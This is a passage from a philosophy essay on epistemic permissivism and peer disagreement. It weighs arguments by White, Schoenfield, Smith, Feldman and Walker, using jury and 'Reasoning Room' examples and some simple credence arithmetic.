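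Interpersonal permissivists can easily answer that Ines would have to treat evidence she considers strong as worthless to keep her earlier credence. A credence of 0.8 is rational for Tom because he started lower. Titelbaum and Kopec conclude that White's argument does not undermine interpersonal permissivism.

The argument is more of a problem for intrapersonal permissivists. If both priors are always open to Ines, she could switch to Tom's when the new evidence arrives and keep her credence at 0.8. Intrapersonal permissivists need a rule against such switching. Interpersonal permissivists also have to say why Ines should stick to the standards she used yesterday, and Titelbaum and Kopec note that Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden have questioned how one could justify such requirements on credences over time. Defenders of uniqueness don't need a separate rule, because they think each body of evidence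 makes only one credence rational. That counts slightly in their favour. But permissivists can accept conditionalization as a basic requirement, and it is a plausible one.

### Credences at the edge

In 2018 Ginger Schultheis gave an argument that Smith groups with the arbitrariness objections. Suppose your evidence permits any credence from 0.4 to 0.7, but you can't tell where the range begins and ends. For all you know, it runs from 0.35 to 0.65, or from 0.45 to 0.75. A credence of 0.55 is rational in all of these cases, but 0.4 is rational in only some of them. It then seems irrational to choose 0.4 when you know 0.55 is safer. But if 0.4 is irrational, the range didn't include it, and the same reasoning applies to the new edge.

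Permissivists can reply that people should aim at accuracy, and that a credence isn't more accurate just because it is more certain to be rational. With the squared penalty, someone whose credence is 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she keeps it and about 0.26 if she moves to 0.55. An interpersonal permissivist can add that the range covers what different people may think. If Tom's standards lead to 0.4, then 0.55 may be rational for someone else, but it isn't a safer option for him. I think this reply succeeds against the argument as I have put it, but it depends on separating rationality from accuracy, which is what bothered Christensen. Ordinarily, if you suspect that your opinion is irrational, you also have some reason to suspect that it is inaccurate.

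### Why do we call opinions rational?

Dogramaci and Horowitz defend uniqueness by asking what people gain from calling each other's opinions rational or irrational. Their answer, as Smith explains it, is that doing so makes testimony reliable. If everyone follows the same good rules for forming beliefs, other people can look at evidence on our behalf, and we can adopt their conclusions as if we had reached them ourselves. Dogramaci and Horowitz argue that the practice serves this purpose best if uniqueness is true. Suppose Tom sits through a trial that Ines misses and then tells her his verdict. If they share the same standards, she can accept it; otherwise, she may also need to know what standards he started from.

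This explains why shared standards would be useful. But Marc-Kevin Daoust pointed out in 2017 that it supports uniqueness only if our practice is as effective as it could be, and perhaps it isn't. In 2019 Schoenfield suggested that the practice has another purpose, to express our views about which ways of forming beliefs lead to the truth. A permissivist can express such views while approving of more than one way.

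David Thorstad's reply, also from 2019, challenges the claim about reliability itself. A community with several methods can compare their results and is less likely to be wrong all at once, so permissivism might do more to help people converge on the truth. In the Reasoning Room, for example, the majority is always right when the ten people use ten different methods. If they all adopted the same one, each would still be right 90% of the time, but they would all agree on the wrong answer to the other 10% of questions.

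## Does permissivism let peers keep disagreeing?

Permissivism alone doesn't settle whether peers can keep disagreeing. Jackson and LaFore say in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* that if peers can rationally reach different conclusions from shared evidence, you may not have to change your mind even when many of your peers disagree with you. But permissivism is about what people can rationally conclude from a given body of evidence, and two jurors who compare verdicts gain new evidence, because each learns what the other thinks.

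The students in Feldman's class needed three claims that are easy to confuse. Applied to the jurors, these are that both were rational before they compared verdicts, that each can know the other was rational, and that each may keep her verdict afterwards. Interpersonal permissivism makes it possible that both were rational, but neither of the other claims follows. A case might be permissive without anyone in it being able to recognize this, and evidence that permits two verdicts may permit only one after you add to it.

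### The dean on the quad

Feldman's best-known case against keeping your opinion when a peer disagrees concerns two people looking out a window. They have equally good eyesight and know each other to be honest. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other seems to see nobody there. Each is justified in their belief until they talk. After that, Feldman thinks, both should suspend judgment, because something odd is going on and neither knows which of them has the problem.

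Feldman uses the case against people who appeal to private evidence. A theist might say that the arguments, taken together, strike her as favouring God's existence, and that the atheist can't share this impression. Feldman replies that "evidence of evidence is evidence". If she knows that the atheist has an equally strong impression on the other side, she has some evidence for atheism, even though she can't have that impression herself. To keep her belief, she needs a reason to trust her own impression more than the atheist's, other than the fact that it is hers.

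This is convincing when each person has something the other lacks. Its implications are less clear in a permissive case, where the jurors have the same evidence and one juror's verdict needn't be a sign that the other has missed anything. In the window case, somebody's eyes or mind must have gone wrong, but permissivists deny that either juror must have reasoned badly. Feldman's conclusion extends to the jurors only if permissivists are mistaken about this, or if disagreement can be a reason for doubt even when everybody has reasoned well.

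### Are you irrational, or just wrong?

Schoenfield thinks that the jurors may keep their verdicts if their case really is permissive. Her argument starts with a case that isn't permissive. You solve a logic problem, then learn that your teacher tossed a coin and, if it landed tails, slipped you a drug that makes people get such problems wrong nearly every time. You should clearly become less confident. You can't reply that your answer is correct and so you can't have taken the drug, because that relies on the very reasoning the drug may have damaged. You have to set that reasoning aside and ask how likely you were to answer correctly.

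Schoenfield distinguishes two principles about when you should lose confidence in a belief. According to Rational Independence, you should lose confidence if, setting your reasoning aside, you think there is a significant chance that the belief is irrational. According to Truth Independence, you should lose confidence if, again setting your reasoning aside, you think there is a significant chance that it is false. The drug gives you both worries. But a juror who knows that either verdict would be rational has no reason to worry that hers is irrational, though she can still worry that it is false.

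Schoenfield accepts Rational Independence but rejects Truth Independence, which would require even the man in the cave to give up his belief in God. He has no teachers, drugs or disagreeing peers to worry about, so nobody in a permissive case could be better placed than he is. She concludes that Truth Independence is inconsistent with permissivism. Defenders of uniqueness don't have this problem, because they can assume that they probably reasoned well and that rational beliefs tend to be true.

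This conclusion is too strong. A member of the Reasoning Room, where ten people judge the same evidence by different methods, can set aside his reasoning about a hypothesis and still expect to be right nine times out of ten. Under Truth Independence, he may keep his belief, at least until he hears from someone else. The principle is a problem only for cases in which a rational person, judged without relying on his reasoning about the hypothesis, seems about as likely to be wrong as right.

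Schoenfield uses a 2007 example from David Christensen to show when people should revise their beliefs. You and a friend add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill, split it, and get different amounts. This has happened many times before, and each of you has been right half the time. Schoenfield agrees that you should become less sure of your figure, because there is a good chance that you are the one who reasoned badly. But she says that a disagreement gives you no reason to abandon your belief if you have reason to think that you and your peer are both rational.

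Her view would avoid two unattractive extremes. If we had to suspend judgment whenever a peer disagreed, we would have few opinions left about politics or religion (Adam Elga called this the worry about spinelessness). If we never had to, we could keep insisting that our own arithmetic was right. Schoenfield admits that you can be dogmatic only where you regard the opposing belief as just as rational as yours. Oddly, this means that if you lose confidence because you suspect that either you or your opponent has misjudged the evidence, and then discover that neither of you made a mistake, on her view you can go back to being confident that he is wrong.

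### Two people in the Reasoning Room

The Reasoning Room can show which independence principle is correct, if Smith is right to find it plausible that everyone in the room is rational to follow their own method. The restaurant case can't show this, because an arithmetic mistake typically makes an answer both irrational and false.

Suppose you and Rosa are two of the ten people, exactly one of whom is wrong each time. You disagree whenever one of you is the odd one out, which happens 10% + 10% = 20% of the time. You are the odd one out in half of those cases and she is in the other half. So each of you is right 90% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when you disagree. (In the remaining 80% of cases you agree and are both right, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.)

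The rule for odds from the jury example gives the same answer. Before you hear from Rosa, the odds that you are right are 9 to 1. If you are right, the odd one out is one of the other nine people, so the chance that Rosa disagrees with you is 1/9. If you are wrong, she is certain to disagree. Once she does, your odds become

9 × (1/9 ÷ 1) = 1,

which is a credence of 0.5.

You should therefore suspend judgment, even though you both reasoned well and both know it. Truth Independence, unlike Rational Independence, gives you a reason to do so. Your record against Rosa is the same as your record against your friend in the restaurant, since in both cases each person is right in half of the disagreements. If you want to know the truth, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the person who is wrong made a mistake or was unlucky.

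The room example doesn't support every form of conciliationism. If a third member sides with you against Rosa, you can be certain that you are right, because there is never more than one odd person out. But simply averaging the three credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would give about 0.63.

Smith discusses a similar case, in which two reliable methods sometimes conflict. Smith concludes that permissivism leads to a contradiction, because it makes belief rational when the rational response is to suspend judgment. But there is no contradiction if belief was rational before the two people compared results and suspending judgment is rational afterwards. The case does refute the idea that two people who know they were both rational may always keep their original beliefs.

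Schoenfield could reply that the members of the room trust their methods because of their record, and the same record shows that each has only an even chance of being right when they disagree. Under any sensible standards, both should then suspend judgment, so their enlarged evidence is no longer permissive. She could say this without accepting Truth Independence for every case, though she would have to qualify her claim about disagreements between rational peers. The theist and the atheist have no comparable record. Apart from their own standards, they have no evidence that people like them are right about God more than half the time, but they also have not learnt that such people are right only half the time.

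Some cases do fit Schoenfield's view. Suppose Ines has a credence of 0.8 in the defendant's guilt. She knows that Tom started with a prior of 0.2 and agrees with him about the strength of the evidence, so she could have worked out his final credence of 0.5 before he told her. He would have reached it whether or not the defendant was guilty, so hearing it leaves her odds unchanged and she can stay at 0.8. If anything should move her, it is the discovery that an equally able person started at 0.2. But Schoenfield's reply makes it easiest to stand firm on questions where nobody can check who is usually right, and those are not the questions where confidence is most justified.

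### Cases that nobody inside can recognise

Schoenfield assumes that people can know they are in a permissive case. Smith argues in *Unacknowledged Permissivism* that they can't know this while remaining rational. Two jurors may rationally reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, but once one of them believes the other verdict is also rational, she is under pressure to revise her own.

Smith bases this on what she calls the anti-arbitrariness requirement, which says that you shouldn't hold an attitude on some evidence while believing that an incompatible attitude is rational on that evidence. She compares holding such an attitude to using a method of reasoning that you consider no better than its rival. The comparison is only partly convincing, since Schoenfield would say that a rival attitude can be as rational as yours but less likely to be accurate. The Reasoning Room raises a further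 problem, because everyone there knows in advance that somebody will rationally dissent. If the dissenter really has the same evidence, the requirement would give all ten people some reason to revise their conclusions, although each is 90% likely to be right. Smith could answer that each person's conclusion gives them evidence the others lack, but then the room isn't a permissive case.

White objected to this kind of view because he couldn't see what would motivate it, and because he thought it natural that a rational belief should survive learning what your evidence permits. Smith reports that Ballantyne and Coffman objected in 2012 that the view makes it essential to permissive cases that nobody can know they are permissive.

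Smith points out that the jury stories usually offered as motivation leave out whether the jurors consider each other's verdicts rational. People in real disagreements often don't consider each other's views rational. Peter van Inwagen corresponded at length with David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly respected, about whether free will is compatible with determinism. He concluded that he must have some insight he couldn't communicate to Lewis, rather than that they were both rational on the same evidence.

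She answers White's other complaint by arguing that learning what your evidence permits gives you new evidence, which can make an old belief irrational. Many attitudes are rational only until we learn more. Mathematicians, for example, were right to suspend judgment about Fermat's Last Theorem until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, although it had been true all along. This shows that White's principle isn't obvious. But Wiles's proof bore directly on whether the theorem was true, whereas the fact that an acquittal would also be rational is much weaker evidence about whether the defendant did it.

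Smith answers the worry about knowledge by introducing a third person, Charlie. Ann believes a proposition and Beth disbelieves it, on the same evidence. Charlie has that evidence and more, including evidence that Ann and Beth are in a permissive case. He can form a belief on his larger evidence and still recognize that both are rational on theirs. If Ann later gets evidence that her original evidence was permissive, she can believe that it was, but she then has to reconsider her opinion, and her new evidence won't be permissive. So outsiders can identify permissive cases, and people can identify ones they used to be in.

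Feldman had already rejected the idea that two people might have a reasonable disagreement without realizing that it is reasonable. If the theist thinks the atheist is missing something, he argued, she needs reasons for thinking so, and once she shares them, either everyone can see who the better judge is or nobody can. Smith's version partly escapes this argument because a juror may have no view on whether her opponent is rational. But Smith acknowledges that a juror who listens carefully is more likely to see the merits of the other side, and once she recognizes the opposing view as rational, she has to reconsider. Schoenfield, by contrast, lets you keep your opinion if you recognize that your opponent is rational.

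### Does conciliationism need uniqueness?

There is a simple argument that permissivism lets peers keep disagreeing. Suppose uniqueness is false, and two people have rational credences of 0.7 and 0.6 in the same claim on the same evidence. On the equal weight view, they should normally both move to 0.65 when they learn that they disagree. But if each knows that both credences are rational, neither seems to have a reason to move. So anyone who says they should move must think that at least one of them has made a mistake.

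One response is to deny that the peers can know both credences are rational and still rationally keep them. Stewart Cohen, who defends the equal weight view in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, also allows only unacknowledged permissive cases. If these positions are compatible, as they seem to be, conciliationists don't need uniqueness, because they can allow that both credences were rational until the peers compared them.

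The Reasoning Room suggests a better answer, which works even if people can acknowledge permissive cases. You have to revise after hearing from Rosa because you are now as likely to be wrong as right, even though neither of you was irrational. Smith describes a standard defence of conciliationism on which disagreement is evidence that some other response is more rational than yours. Acknowledged permissive cases are a problem for that defence, but conciliationists don't need it if they treat disagreement as evidence that a belief is false.

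Uniqueness doesn't imply conciliationism either. If only one of two jurors judged the evidence correctly, perhaps she may stand firm while the other has to change her mind. Feldman calls this the hard line and accepts it for astrology, whose defenders are making a mistake. He rejects it for harder questions. A theist who has talked everything through with an atheist has to consider two propositions, that God exists and that their shared evidence supports God's existence. The atheist's opinion gives her a reason to doubt the second, even if she judged the evidence correctly, and Feldman thinks she can't reasonably suspend judgment about it and go on believing in God.

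Cohen likewise holds that someone who already has the rationally correct credence should give equal weight to a peer. On the other side, Schoenfield reports that Brian Weatherson, and perhaps White, would let you keep a correct answer even after learning about the drug in your coffee. That is hard to accept in the restaurant. The friend who added correctly has a better reason for her figure, but she can't tell from the inside that she is the one who has it. Uniqueness leaves this dispute open, because it doesn't say how much a peer's opinion adds to your evidence. The possible combinations look like this:

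| | You should revise | You may stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniqueness** | Feldman, on hard questions | Feldman, on astrology |
| **Permissivism** | Smith, if you think the rival attitude is rational | Schoenfield, if you think both attitudes are rational; Smith, if you don't think the rival attitude is |

### Disputes with more than two sides

Most of these examples have two sides, but many philosophical disputes have more. Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, cites a survey in which 25.9% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology, 23.6% consequentialism and 18.2% virtue ethics. Walker argues that permissivism helps much less with many-sided disputes like this one.

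Suppose four political philosophers defend four theories, exactly one of which is true. John Rawls only slightly favours his own theory of justice, giving it a credence of 0.52. That leaves 0.48 for the other three, or 0.16 each if he divides it equally. Even then, he has to think he is more than three times as likely to be right as any one of his colleagues, and more likely to be right than all three combined. He may sincerely call them rational, but it is hard to see how he can regard them as equals.

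Walker illustrates this with a cruel god who makes each of the four bet two billion lives for or against his own theory. She tells them that they have all responded rationally to the evidence. Knowing this doesn't help them, since only one can be right. If each bets on his own theory, three-quarters of the world's population dies, whereas only a quarter dies if each bets against it. Walker thinks that unless philosophers are willing to claim superiority over their peers, they should regard their own theories as probably false, even if they consider them more likely than any single rival.

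Rawls might answer that there are only two sides, his theory and its negation, and that giving them 0.52 and 0.48 is hardly arrogant. But each of his colleagues could also set their own theory against its negation, and Rawls would still be giving each of their theories only 0.16.

Walker also argues that such disputes require evidence to be implausibly permissive. If two people each give their own side 0.51, their credences add up to 1.02, which is 0.02 more than a single consistent person's could. With four people and four sides, the total is 2.04, an excess of 1.04. This measure is questionable because it grows with the number of people. It makes the four-way dispute seem to require more permissive evidence than a dispute in which two people each give their own side 0.85, where the excess is 0.7. Yet those two people are much further apart about any one proposition, at 0.85 and 0.15, than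 two members of the group of four, at 0.51 and about 0.16.

The argument from the bet is better, though it doesn't defeat permissivism in every case. Walker allows that Rawls could have a credence of 0.4 in his own theory and 0.2 in each of the others, while his colleagues favour theirs to the same degree. They would still disagree, perhaps rationally, but none of them would believe his own theory. Walker also accepts that the bet doesn't work against permissivism in a dispute with only two sides, because neither person has to think that his opponent is more likely to be right.
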